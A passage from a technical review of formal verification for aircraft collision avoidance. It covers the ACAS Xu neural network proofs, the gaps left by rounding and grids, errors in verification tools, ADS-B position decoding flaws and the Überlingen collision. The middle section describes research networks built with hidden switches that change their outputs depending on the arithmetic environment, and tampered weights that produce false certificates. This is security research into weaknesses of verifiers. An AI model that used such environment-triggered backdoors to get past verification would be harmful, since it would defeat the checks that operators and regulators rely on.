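The simulations also produced a narrower range of failures than the backward search. Their same-altitude NMACs had a slow ownship, averaging 133 ft/s, and a fast intruder, averaging 998 ft/s. Across all 150 million same-altitude runs, no ownship in an NMAC flew faster than 452 ft/s and no intruder flew slower than 928 ft/s. The backward search found same-altitude NMACs with an ownship at 882 ft/s and, in the case with the jump in bearing, an intruder at 390 ft/s. A developer who relied on the simulations might have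 concluded that only very fast intruders are dangerous.

None of these figures is a failure rate for real traffic, because the starting situations were spread evenly over the operating range.

### Where the proofs succeeded

Most of the failures involved a slow ownship, so Bak and Tran next tried a fast one. With the ownship restricted to 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s and finer rounding, they proved that no encounter in the operating range leads to an NMAC. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It applies only to the system with rounded inputs, not to the original networks, which can give different advice for the same situation. It also covers few speeds that matter in practice, because 1,000 ft/s is 592 knots and the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds only up to 600 knots. When Bak and Tran lowered the ownship's speed to between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, they found the third case in the table.

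Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, had already proved a partial guarantee for the original networks, without rounding. They worked forwards from the starting situations, which they divided into 198,764 small boxes. For each box, they computed a set guaranteed to contain every position the aircraft could reach. If the set stayed clear of the collision zone until the intruder had left sensor range, the box was safe. If not, they split the box into eight and tried again, up to twice. After 12 days of computing, they had proved safety for 90.3% of the starting situations.

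The remaining 9.7% are undecided because the enlarged sets touched the collision zone. Intruders approaching from the front left or front right caused most of the difficulty, and only about 75% of those situations passed.

The guarantee holds only under narrow conditions. Both aircraft are at the same altitude, so the guarantee covers only five of the 45 networks. The ownship flies at exactly 700 ft/s, and the intruder flies in a straight line at exactly 600 ft/s. The encounter begins when the intruder comes within 8,000 ft, which in a head-on approach leaves less than six seconds before the aircraft are 500 ft apart. Clavière and colleagues checked for collisions throughout each second, whereas Bak and Tran, like Julian and Kochenderfer, checked only at one-second intervals.

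Julian and Kochenderfer proved complete safety only for the simplified systems, VCAS and HCAS. They divided the possible situations into small cells and used a faster verification tool, ReluVal, to list every advisory that a network might give in each cell. They then repeatedly computed which cells the aircraft could reach next, until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. VCAS required 653,600 cells and 52.5 million ReluVal queries, while HCAS required 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time.

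The VCAS proof assumes the intruder flies level. If pilots respond to a climb or descent advisory immediately and with exactly the expected acceleration, the aircraft stay at least 390 ft apart vertically when they meet. If the acceleration is off by up to 5 ft/s², the proof still holds, but the guaranteed separation falls to 101 ft, which is 1 ft above the requirement, and the proof fails when the error is 6 ft/s².

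The proof also fails when the pilot responds three seconds late. Suppose the intruder is just above the ownship and the system advises a descent. The pilot is still following earlier advice to climb, so the ownship rises past the intruder. The system then advises a climb, but by now the pilot is following the advice to descend. The advice can keep reversing like this until the aircraft collide. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the proof by adding a rule that blocks a second reversal.

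For HCAS, the ownship flies at 200 ft/s and the intruder flies in a straight line at 185 ft/s. The proof guarantees a separation of 1,046 ft, but only if the ownship turns at exactly the ordered rate. To allow an error of 0.2 degrees per second, Julian and Kochenderfer had to retrain the networks with a lower penalty for alerts, so the system alerts more often. When they set the two speeds equal, the proof failed. The failure may be due to the enlarged sets, so it is not evidence that HCAS is dangerous in those conditions.

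In both HCAS and the study by Clavière and colleagues, the ownship is faster than the intruder. Bak and Tran's proof allows a faster intruder, but only if the ownship is flying at close to 600 knots or more. These conditions are a poor fit for a system meant for unmanned aircraft, many of which are slower than the airliners around them.

### What "unsafe" means for a prototype

No aircraft ever flew with the prototype networks as its threat logic. When Bak and Tran call the networks unsafe, they mean that at least one encounter within the declared operating range ends in a near mid-air collision (NMAC), even when the sensors are perfect and the aircraft follows every advisory exactly. The replays on the original networks establish this beyond reasonable doubt.

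These NMACs do not show whether the flaw came from the compression. Bak and Tran did not run their encounters on an early table, which might have given the same advice in the tail chase. They also left out the averaging over possible positions and the online adjustments, which might have prevented some of these NMACs or caused others.

In three of the four cases, the intruder flies faster than 650 knots, which is beyond the range of the ACAS Xu standard and well above an airliner's normal speed. A designer could reasonably exclude these cases by narrowing the operating range. The fourth case is more worrying because it would remain. It involves a drone at 66 knots and an aircraft at 231 knots, which could easily meet in ordinary airspace, and neither the ten properties nor 150 million simulations at the same altitude had revealed that the advice could fail this way.

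## What is lost in grids, rounding and the verification tool?

A proof can miss unsafe behaviour if the analysis covers only a table's grid points, rounds the aircraft's positions, checks for collisions only once a second or assumes exact arithmetic, or if the verification tool has bugs. In collision avoidance, the grid, the rounded positions and the one-second checks all leave gaps in published results, although those results do not include a collision that was missed because of one. Researchers have demonstrated failures from computer arithmetic and false proofs from verification tools outside collision avoidance, in image classifiers and synthetic test networks.

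### Between the grid points

In the run 13 table of ACAS X, the grid points for height difference are 50 ft apart for differences up to 400 ft. The spacing then grows to 100, 200, 400 and finally 4,000 ft. Between grid points, the system interpolates the scores at the corners of the surrounding cell.

The first section showed that an advisory can win halfway between two grid points without winning at either. The same can happen in the middle of a cell with two dimensions, say distance and height, as these invented scores show:

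| | Corner A | Corner B | Corner C | Corner D | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Descend | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Do not climb | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Do not descend | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2.5 |
| No advisory | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

At the centre, each corner counts for a quarter, so "no advisory" has the highest score. It wins in about 15% of the cell, so the system would issue no advisory there even though it issues one at all four corners. Checking the edges of the cell would not reveal this either, because halfway between two neighbouring corners, the advisories that win at those corners score 5 each, against 4 for "no advisory".

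Jeannin and colleagues state that when all the corners of a cell have the same advisory, it is enough to check whether that advisory is safe at the corners. If one advisory has the highest score at every corner, no weighted average of those scores can put another ahead of it inside the cell. But whether checking the corners is enough also depends on the size of the cell, because an unsafe region can fit between two safe corners.

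Suppose the ownship is descending at 3,000 ft/min and receives "climb at 1,500 ft/min". A level intruder is 200 ft below and closing head-on at 800 ft/s. If the pilot immediately pulls up at g/4, the advisory is safe with the intruder 1,500 ft away horizontally, because the intruder passes before the ownship gets close to its height. It is also safe at 8,500 ft, because the ownship is climbing again by then. At 5,000 ft, the aircraft pass about 45 ft apart, because the ownship is near its lowest point when they meet.

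The ACAS X grid is much finer than this, with points about 500 ft apart on average at distances between 1,000 and 40,000 ft. In a head-on encounter, the unsafe stretch is always at least 1,000 ft long, the width of the NMAC zone, so some grid point will usually fall inside it. If the intruder will pass 490 ft to one side, the stretch can shrink to 200 ft and fit between two points.

Cells whose corners have different advisories are harder to check. Jeannin and colleagues proposed to flag a cell if the same advisory is unsafe somewhere in it and optimal somewhere in it. This test can flag safe cells, because the unsafe and optimal regions may not overlap, so they would then sample the flagged cell or split it into smaller ones and repeat the test. Their method for showing that an unsafe advisory is never optimal in a cell replaces the question with a series of simpler optimisation problems,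 chosen so that any error is on the safe side. They do not report an unsafe ACAS X advisory that appears only between grid points, but their published comparison cannot rule one out.

### Rounded positions

Bak and Tran avoided unchecked points by rounding each situation before the network receives it, but a proof about the controller with rounding may not hold for the original.

For example, suppose the rounding treats every intruder between 10,000 and 10,250 ft away as if it were 10,125 ft away. The network advises a turn at 10,125 ft but "clear of conflict" beyond 10,200 ft. The rounded system therefore advises a turn throughout the interval, and the proof doesn't cover the straight path that the aircraft would fly under the original system when the intruder is between 10,200 and 10,250 ft away.

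A counterexample is easier than a proof to transfer from the rounded system to the original. Bak and Tran replayed collisions from the rounded system on the original networks. If a collision did not recur, they halved one of the rounding steps and searched again. They prove that this procedure must end either with a real collision in the original system or with a proof that the rounded system is safe.

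The rounded and original systems differed in practice. For ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, Bak and Tran had to refine the rounding before they found a collision that also happened with the original networks. This kind of difference is less worrying because the rounded system looked worse than the original. They do not report a case in which the rounded system was safe and the original was not, and their method does not check for one.

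One solution is to build the rounding step into the aircraft's software. The controller then behaves like a large lookup table, and the proof applies to it directly. Bak and Tran expect this to reduce performance slightly and suggest it could suit certification. Proofs also need much less computation. With the two fixed speeds that Julian and Kochenderfer had used for HCAS, Bak and Tran proved the rounded prototype networks safe in 61 seconds on a server with 128 virtual processors. The proof for the smaller HCAS networks took 227 hours of processor time.

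### Between the seconds

Bak and Tran also checked for collisions only once a second, when the system updates its advice. Their analysis allows each aircraft to fly at up to 1,200 ft/s. Two aircraft flying head-on at that speed close by 2,400 ft in a second, so they cross the 1,000 ft wide NMAC zone in 0.42 seconds. If the timing is random, a direct hit has a 58% chance of falling entirely between two checks. For the airliners in the first section's example, which close at 900 knots, the chance is about one in three.

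Checking only at intervals affects Bak and Tran's proof of safety, which covers an ownship flying at 1,000 ft/s or more. At those speeds, any approaching head-on intruder can cross the zone between checks. The search works backwards from states in which the aircraft are inside the zone at a check, so it misses encounters where this happens. The collisions that Bak and Tran found are unaffected, because each is an NMAC at the moment of a check.

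Bak and Tran point out that they could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets of situations it starts from. The simplest way is to enlarge the zone by the distance the aircraft can close in half a second, since every moment is within half a second of a check. At a closing speed of 2,400 ft/s, the radius would grow from 500 to 1,700 ft, and the proof might then fail because of harmless encounters.

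One-second checks are good enough at low speeds, by the same arithmetic. The two HCAS aircraft can close by at most 385 ft in a second, so Julian and Kochenderfer's guarantee of 1,046 ft at each check keeps them at least 850 ft apart between checks.

### Sums that depend on their order

Most verification tools treat a neural network as a formula over real numbers. Computers use *floating-point arithmetic*, which keeps only a fixed number of binary digits and rounds after every operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. The sum 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 therefore gives 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 when the subtraction is done first. In the 64-bit format, both orders give 1, and a sum like this goes wrong only with much larger numbers.

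A neuron in the prototype networks adds up as many as 50 products. The order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and even how many inputs the computer handles at once. When several processing units share the work, the order can change from one run to the next.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that this breaks the usual guarantee. A careful verifier allows for its own rounding by working with intervals, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up. The interval is certain to contain the exact real-number result, but it may not contain the result another computer produces.

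Suppose a neuron adds 512 ones, then adds 16,777,216, and then subtracts 16,777,216. In that order, no step needs rounding, so a verifier working in 32-bit floating point obtains an interval that contains only 512. A computer that starts with 16,777,216 rounds away each 1 it adds, so its answer is 0. The verifier's interval is correct for the real-number formula but excludes a result that the deployed network can produce.

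Szász and colleagues used this effect to build networks that behave differently once deployed. They added a small component whose output depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic. Other added parts use that output as a switch that either leaves the network's answers alone or changes them. The computing environment triggers the switch, so no special input is needed.

The experiment used five altered versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each contained a switch, triggered in two versions by the precision of the arithmetic and in three by the order of operations. An altered network classified 98.11% of test images correctly with the switch off and 0.11% with it on. One of them scored 0.11% on a graphics processor when it handled images one at a time, and 98.11% in groups of ten on the same processor with the same library.

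The researchers then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, on 100 images each. All ten configurations detected the easiest of the order-dependent networks, and four detected the next easiest. None detected the hardest, or the network that responded to a precision different from the verifier's own. The hardest network is a weaker example than the other order-dependent ones because its switch never turned on in any of the eight computing environments the researchers tried.

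### How much does ordinary rounding matter?

Those results require somebody to tamper with the network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also looked at networks that nobody had tampered with. The paper studies a fast kind of check on image classifiers, which uses the winning class's lead over each rival and a bound on how quickly that lead can shrink as the image changes. If the lead is too large to disappear within a given distance of the original image, the check certifies that every image within that distance gets the same answer.

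Murray attacked a certifier that had a machine-checked proof of correctness and made no rounding errors of its own, because it calculated in exact fractions. Murray still found false certificates for all three networks tested. They involved changes to the image of between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter in practice. At the distances researchers normally use, 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no false certificates for ordinary test images.

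An attacker who controlled the network's weights could change this. Murray added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the next layer. In real-number arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but on a computer the huge intermediate numbers cause large rounding errors that remain after the cancellation. The digit-recognition network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images at the normal distance, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. On a network for colour photographs, at least 370 certificates were false, 7.9% of those issued.

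Neither study tested a collision avoidance network. If Murray's results for untampered networks also hold for such networks, rounding should change the advice only where two advisories have almost equal scores. In 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error in a sum of 50 products is at most about three millionths of the sum of their absolute values. Advisories with almost equal scores are about equally good by the network's estimate, so a switch between them is not obviously dangerous. But the switch changes the flight path, and a closed-loop proof would have to cover both paths.

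Avionics should be easier to verify than the machines in these experiments, because a certified unit runs fixed software on known hardware. Szász and colleagues say that interval-based verifiers would be sound if they followed the exact order of operations, precision and rounding of a predictable computer.

Murray also offers a solution that works for any order of addition, as long as the number format is known and no number grows too large for it. It calculates the largest possible rounding error separately and certifies an image only if the lead is big enough to cover that too. The new check rejected every certificate that Murray had shown to be false. It rejected few correct certificates except on the colour photographs, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of the rejected ones. Murray checked the theory in the Rocq theorem prover, but a separate, unverified Python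 program issues the certificates.

### When the verifier is wrong

Verification tools have become much faster at the ACAS Xu problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 186 of these problems, drawn from the ten properties described earlier, with a time limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools solved all 186 and agreed that the property holds in 139 and fails in 47. In 2017, Reluplex took 50 hours to solve one of these problems.

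On the ACAS Xu problems, the organisers penalised other tools for errors: Agate 46 times, ACT three times and nnenum once. Across the competition's main track of 3,373 problems, Agate had 955 penalties, NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, had one.

These counts include missing and invalid counterexamples, so they are not counts of false safety proofs. Agate's developer explained that a last-minute bug had corrupted the tool's counterexamples. On ACAS Xu, Agate received credit for 85 proofs and no counterexamples, so it had probably recognised most of the 46 failures but reported invalid counterexamples for them. That error is much less dangerous than declaring an unsafe network safe.

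Rounding had also made the competition's rules ambiguous. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove a property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it, and in principle both could be right under the rules. In 2026, a counterexample had to satisfy the conditions exactly to count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that borderline cases remain, because the program that checks the counterexamples also rounds.

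A false claim that a network is safe is harder to catch than a false counterexample, which anyone can check by running it through the network. A tool that only reports "safe" gives others nothing to check. Competition organisers can compare the results of different tools, but this doesn't help when only one tool can solve a problem. In the 2023 competition, the tool Marabou reported a proof for every problem in a set of image-recognition networks, and nobody else found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound.

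Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) devised a test for such errors in *SoundnessBench*. They trained small networks to give the right answer almost everywhere in an allowed range of inputs but the wrong answer at one point they had chosen, so a verifier that declares the network safe over that range must be wrong. The training had two competing goals, to make the answer at the chosen point wrong by a very small margin and to correct every other error found by repeated attacks on the network. They kept only the chosen points that much stronger attacks also missed, which left 206 counterexamples in 26 networks.

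Three well-known verification tools have given false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did so for some networks that contain averaging layers, which replace each patch of an image with its mean. Both relied on the same software library, which treated neighbouring patches as if they never overlapped and gave no warning when they did. The developers fixed the error after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for three other networks. Its developers suspected the connection to an outside optimisation program but did not find the exact cause.

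The shared library weakens the common argument that these tools can be trusted because several of them agree. Two verifiers can make the same mistake if they use the same code. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 competition adopted a set of problems of this kind in which every case had a counterexample, so any claim of safety probably indicated a bug.

None of the tools that Zhou and colleagues tested gave a false proof for a plain, fully connected ReLU network, the type used for the ACAS Xu prototypes. The errors appeared in newer and more complicated kinds of network. This is some reassurance, though not proof, that the three tools were right about the 139 properties on which they agreed.

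### Proofs that a small program can check

A better answer is for the verifier to output its reasoning, so that a much simpler program can check it. The toy network from the previous section shows how this can work. Its output is max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with x between 0 and 1. Suppose a tool claims that the output can never reach 1.5. Its proof could consist of two cases:

- If x is zero or more, the output equals x. An output of at least 1.5 would require x to be at least 1.5, but x is at most 1.
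- If x is zero or less, the output equals −x. An output of at least 1.5 would require x to be −1.5 or less, but x is at least 0.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover every possible x and that the inequalities within each case contradict each other. This check does not depend on how the verifier found the cases or in what order it tried them. A real network may require a very long list of cases, but each one is still checked by combining inequalities. If the checker uses exact fractions, it does no rounding that could hide an error.

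With such a proof, it would not matter who or what wrote the verifier. This has become a practical question because an AI coding tool, directed by developers for two months, wrote most of the verifier Vibecheck. Vibecheck came second in the 2026 competition, had no penalties in the main track, and was one of the three tools to solve every ACAS Xu problem.

The competition does not yet require proofs of safety. Ladner and colleagues call such a requirement a longer-term goal, as research on generating proofs grows. Zhou and colleagues note that the existing method for producing proofs works with only one verifier, so it cannot test most of the others.

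A checked proof removes the need to trust the verifier, but it applies only to the formula the verifier was given. If that formula uses real numbers, rounding in the deployed network can make the conclusion false, as happened with the certifier that Murray attacked.

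## What if the aircraft's picture of the traffic is wrong?

A safety theorem does not cover an aircraft that has only estimates of positions unless the theorem allows for errors in those estimates. Most of the proofs described so far do not, although the 1997 TCAS proof by Lygeros and Lynch does. In flight, the system relies on radio signals, which give some coordinates much more accurately than others.

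### How an aircraft locates the traffic around it

TCAS II sends out radio interrogations, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply. According to the FAA booklet on TCAS, the system typically interrogates a distant aircraft every five seconds and a close one every second. It cannot detect an aircraft that has no working transponder.

The time a reply takes to arrive gives the distance. Radio waves travel 984 ft in a microsecond, so a timing error of a tenth of a microsecond changes the measured distance by only about 50 ft.

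Altitude is different because the intruder's own altimeter measures it, and TCAS receives the figure in steps of 25 or 100 ft. With 100 ft steps, rounding alone can cause an error of 50 ft, half the 100 ft vertical threshold for an NMAC. Vertical speed is harder still, since the software has to work it out from changes in altitude. An intruder climbing steadily at 500 ft/min reports the same altitude for 12 seconds and then jumps by 100 ft. A vertical speed calculated directly from readings one second apart would be zero until the jump and then 6,000 ft/min. The software smooths out such jumps, but if an error of 120 ft/min remains, it adds up to 60 ft over 30 seconds.

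Bearing is the weakest measurement, which the system estimates from differences in the signal's strength and phase. Katz and colleagues describe this as difficult and note that the errors are correlated over time, so one bad reading tends to follow another. For example, an error of 10 degrees would misplace an intruder 7.5 nautical miles away by about 8,000 ft. TCAS II can issue its vertical advisories without bearing, but ACAS Xu's horizontal table uses bearing as an input, so ACAS Xu needs better sources for it.

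One such source is *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast* (ADS-B), in which each aircraft broadcasts its own position, usually from satellite navigation. In *Proposals for the amendment of Annex 10, Volume IV* (2020), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) lets ACAS X base advisories on ADS-B data only after checking the data by interrogation. If the check fails, the system must return to interrogating the intruder. Interference with satellite navigation, including deliberately false signals, can also affect collision avoidance systems.

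### Averaging over possible positions

ACAS X averages each advisory's score over weighted samples of the possible situation. Katz and colleagues say this works better than the single estimate that TCAS II uses, but the advisory with the best average may not be the best one in any of the sampled situations.

Suppose the sensors cannot tell whether the intruder will pass just above or just below the ownship, and the two are equally likely. With invented figures, a manoeuvre away from the intruder always prevents an NMAC, a manoeuvre towards it leads to one 10% of the time, and no advisory leads to one 3% of the time. The penalty is 1,000 for an NMAC and 1 for an alert:

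| | Intruder passes above | Intruder passes below | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | −101 | −1 | −51 |
| Descend | −1 | −101 | −51 |
| No advisory | −30 | −30 | −30 |

The system issues no advisory, which is sensible because guessing a direction would lead to a near mid-air collision (NMAC) 5% of the time. It would command a descent only if the probability that the intruder passes above exceeded 71%.

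A comparison like Jeannin and colleagues' would look up each situation separately, find "descend" in one and "climb" in the other, and pass both. Yet the aircraft receives neither advisory, and in either situation it runs a 3% risk that the right advisory would have removed. To cover the system's real decisions, the comparison would have to test combinations of situations and weights, of which there are infinitely many. In this example it would also show that no advisory is safe in both situations, which only a better sensor or an earlier decision could change.

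Researchers call this averaging technique QMDP, and its known limit is that it treats all uncertainty as if it will vanish after one step. The designers calculate each score in the table for an exactly known state, assuming that the next state will also be known exactly and that the system will choose the best advisory there. The score of −30 for "no advisory" is therefore based on the assumption that it will be clear a second later where the intruder is going. If the sensor data are still ambiguous then, the averages will be about the same and the system will wait again, with less time left to manoeuvre.

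Some sensor errors do last. An intruder flying level at 15,040 ft may report 15,000 ft every second for the whole encounter.

### One message, 1,800 possible positions

NASA researchers have gone much further in analyzing how ADS-B messages encode positions, which is one link in this chain. They found that the published rules could misplace an aircraft by 360 nautical miles, even with exact arithmetic.

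An ADS-B message has 35 bits for latitude and longitude. Dividing the globe evenly with 17 bits for each would give a precision worse than 300 metres. *Compact Position Reporting* (CPR) achieves about 5 metres by leaving out the part of the position that rarely changes. It divides latitude into zones about 360 nautical miles long, and each zone into 131,072 bins about 17 ft wide. The message contains the number of the bin but not of the zone. Longitude works the same way, with fewer zones towards the poles. A single message therefore matches about 1,800 positions on the globe (Dutle, 2024, *Formal Methods in the Field Air*).

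The receiver can find the right zone in two ways. In *local decoding*, it starts from a position known to be near the aircraft, such as the last one it decoded, and chooses the closest matching bin. In *global decoding*, it combines an "even" message, which uses 60 latitude zones, with an "odd" message, which uses 59. Aircraft send both kinds, and the two bin numbers together identify the zone if the aircraft has not moved far between messages.

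The published standard set a limit for each method. For local decoding, the known position had to be within half a zone of the aircraft, about 180 nautical miles. For global decoding, the aircraft could move at most half the difference in size between an odd and an even zone, about 3 nautical miles, between the two messages. The standard enforced this limit by requiring both messages to arrive within ten seconds and assuming a maximum speed.

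Pilots and manufacturers had reported wrong positions, and an FAA official suggested that NASA's formal methods team investigate.

### Eight feet too generous

In 2017, Dutle, Moscato and colleagues tried to prove in the theorem prover PVS that decoding works within the published limits, but found counterexamples (*A Formal Analysis of the Compact Position Reporting Algorithm*).

In one example, the aircraft is at latitude 5.99999998° and the receiver's known position is at 2.99999999°. Even zones are 6 degrees long, and the two positions are slightly less than 3 degrees apart, so they meet the requirement. The aircraft is so close to 6° that the encoder rounds its position to exactly 6°, the centre of bin 0 in the next zone. The receiver then picks the bin 0 nearest to its own position. The one at 6° is slightly more than 3 degrees away and the one at 0° slightly less, so the receiver places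 the aircraft at the equator, 360 nautical miles from its true position.

The published limit applied to the distance to the aircraft, but the decoder works with the centre of the bin, which can be half a bin (about 8 ft) further away. Reducing the limit of 180 nautical miles by that amount is enough to make local decoding correct. Global decoding had the same flaw, which the researchers fixed by reducing its limit of 3 nautical miles by one bin (about 17 ft). They proved that, with the tighter limits, the receiver always recovers latitude and longitude to within half a bin. The longitude part of the global proof took 763 commands.

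These counterexamples arise only when an aircraft is within a few feet of the limit. For global decoding, it would also have to fly at about 1,100 knots to cover 3 nautical miles in the ten seconds allowed. Dutle and colleagues do not link any pilot's report to the faulty limits, and such coincidences seem too rare to explain many of the reports.

A receiver can also exceed a decoding range limit that is correct. The manufacturer uAvionix found that one of its own receivers was picking up aircraft more than 220 nautical miles away and decoding their positions using its own position as the reference, a method that works only up to 180 nautical miles. In one case, it decoded two positions for the same aircraft, 38 seconds apart, that were nearly 100 nautical miles from each other, which would require a speed of about 9,300 knots.

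### Rounding errors of 1,500 nautical miles

The proof with the tighter limits assumes exact arithmetic. *A Formally Verified Floating-Point Implementation of the Compact Position Reporting Algorithm*, by Titolo, Moscato and colleagues, shows how far off a straightforward program can be when it uses 32-bit floating-point arithmetic instead. The program placed an aircraft at latitude −77.368° and longitude 180° about 1,500 nautical miles from its true position, even though the aircraft met the tighter limits.

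CPR is sensitive to rounding errors because it repeatedly rounds numbers down to a whole number. If the exact value is 1 but the computer has 0.999999, the result is 0 instead of 1. An error of one millionth has become an error of one, which can shift the position by a whole zone.

The failures were common in 32-bit arithmetic. When Dutle and colleagues ran the test cases printed in the standard, the program encoded 162 of 232 latitudes wrongly. It also got 46 of 116 positions wrong in local decoding and 28 of 116 in global decoding. In 64-bit arithmetic, the standard's formula for encoding latitude was off by one in 27,259 of about 4.3 billion cases, while a simplified version produced no errors.

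Titolo and colleagues rewrote the algorithm to use fewer operations and, where possible, to multiply and divide only by powers of two, which normally causes no rounding. They then proved that the new formulas are equivalent to the standard's in exact arithmetic, and that the 64-bit C program stays close enough to them. The program's encoding has no rounding error, and its decoding error is less than half a bin. In 2021, Dutle, Moscato and colleagues extended the work to all four types of position message in *Formal Analysis of the Compact Position Reporting Algorithm*, and added a verified version that uses only 32-bit integers.

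So these proofs cover the program itself, unlike most of the neural network proofs. This is easier for CPR because it consists of only a few short formulas.

### Did the standard change?

The standards bodies revised the standard in December 2020. According to NASA's *Compact Position Reporting Algorithm*, the two verified C programs became the standard's reference implementations. Dutle calls the faulty limits the "previous" requirements. The FAA's *TSO-C166c* (2022) requires new models of ADS-B equipment to meet the revised standard.

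The FAA's *Inclusion of Additional Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out Technical Standard Orders* (2023) accepts both versions and sets no date for replacing the older one, so older equipment can stay in service. An older unit that works reliably needs no change, because the corrections do not alter the algorithm's logic. But the proofs about the new programs do not cover the older unit's code.

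The interrogation check limits how much a wrong broadcast position can affect collision avoidance. An intruder that broadcasts a position 360 nautical miles away but replies from five miles away would fail the check, and ACAS X would use the measured distance instead.

### What a theorem should assume about sensors

The safe region from the first section can absorb sensor errors if the theorem states how large they may be. Let the errors be at most e₁ in distance, e₂ in closing speed, e₃ in relative height and e₄ in the intruder's vertical speed. For a descent below an intruder that appears to be flying level, the condition becomes

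for every time t ≥ 0: |r − vt| > 500 + e₁ + e₂t, or h > h(t) + 100 + e₃ + e₄t

where r, v and h are now the measured values. If they pass this wider test, the true values pass the original one, so the existing proof still applies.

The system has to alert earlier to allow for errors in its measurements. With an altitude error of 50 ft and a vertical speed error of 2 ft/s (120 ft/min), the required gap after 30 seconds grows from 100 to 210 ft. In the first section's encounter, the worst-case pilot passed about 150 ft below the intruder. That is no longer enough, so the system would have to order the descent about three seconds sooner.

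The theorem also needs a probability that the bounds hold. If they fail in one encounter in 1,000, even a correct proof allows an NMAC in one encounter in 1,000. The probability should be for whole encounters, because a figure per reading is misleading when errors persist from one second to the next. Such probabilities can be badly wrong. ICAO used to require that fewer than one in a million tracks from modern, individually addressed transponders correspond to no real aircraft. After a review found that figure incorrect, ICAO's 2020 proposal changed it to one in 1,000.

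Finally, the aircraft should check the bounds in flight where it can. Dutle and colleagues proposed such a check for global decoding, in place of the assumed maximum speed. The receiver would collect three alternating messages, even-odd-even or odd-even-odd, and compare the first with the last. If their bin numbers differ by less than 1,000, the sender has moved less than 3 nautical miles, as long as it could not have crossed a whole zone between those messages. The check works for much faster aircraft, and slow ones no longer have to meet the ten-second limit.

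Checks can also cause problems. Some TCAS II units track distant aircraft by ADS-B and switch to interrogation as those aircraft come closer. ICAO found that this switch sometimes produced false advisories because varying delays in the intruder's avionics made its broadcast position jump. Its paper on *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* reports a fix through a service bulletin and an airworthiness directive.

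Interrogation is also a much better check on distance than on altitude. The ownship measures the distance, but the altitude in the reply comes from the intruder's altimeter. The FAA booklet lists the accuracy of that report among the things TCAS depends on. If the altimeter is wrong by 200 ft, every reply can repeat the same error, and the vertical separation that the theorem guarantees may not exist.

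## How can a system work as designed while aircraft collide?

A collision avoidance system can follow its logic correctly and still fail to prevent a collision. The crew may not follow its advice, the system may not be allowed to act at that altitude, or its requirements may leave out part of the danger. All three problems occurred across two collisions that killed 138 people in total, over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 and over the Potomac River in Washington in 2025. TCAS II worked as specified in both.

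### Überlingen: either instruction would have worked

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying towards the same point at 36,000 ft. The Zurich controller responsible for both did not notice the conflict in time. The timeline below comes from the official German report, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), and from the journalist David Learmount, who gives the timing of the controller's orders.

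| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing 757 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller: descend quickly to 35,000 ft | |
| 36 | TCAS: "climb" | TCAS: "descend" |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 ft | Collision at 34,890 ft |

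The Tupolev's crew had already begun descending when TCAS issued a climb advisory. In the BFU transcript, one crew member says "it says 'climb'" and another says "he is guiding us down". The crew kept descending. The 757's crew switched off the autopilot two seconds after its own advisory and was descending at 1,500 ft/min twelve seconds later.

The Tupolev and the 757 had each descended about 1,100 ft when they collided. If either had stayed level, the other would have passed about 1,100 ft below it. The controller's plan and the TCAS plan would each have separated the aircraft, but one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

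The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev's descent against its advisory. The Swiss air navigation company had for years tolerated one controller working alone at quiet times of night while the other rested. The BFU also found that the rules on TCAS, from the international regulations down to the operators' manuals, were incomplete and partly contradictory. According to the BFU, as quoted by FlightGlobal, the design of TCAS allows for no procedure after an advisory other than following it. The system therefore depended on pilots following their advisories, an assumption that the rules did not properly support.

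The 1997 proof by Lygeros and Lynch makes the same assumption, so it would not have covered this encounter even though TCAS had chosen opposite advisories. The game models of Cleaveland and colleagues can treat a crew that disobeys its advisory as a manoeuvring intruder.

### Why TCAS did not reverse its advice

Once the Tupolev was clearly descending, version 7.0 of TCAS could in principle have reversed the 757's advisory from "descend" to "climb". But EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing for pilots from the European air traffic organisation, explains that version 7.0 would not reverse an advisory while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 ft of each other in altitude, which can easily happen when both are descending from the same altitude. EUROCONTROL lists this flaw as a contributory factor in the Überlingen collision and in an earlier accident at Yaizu, Japan, in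 2001.

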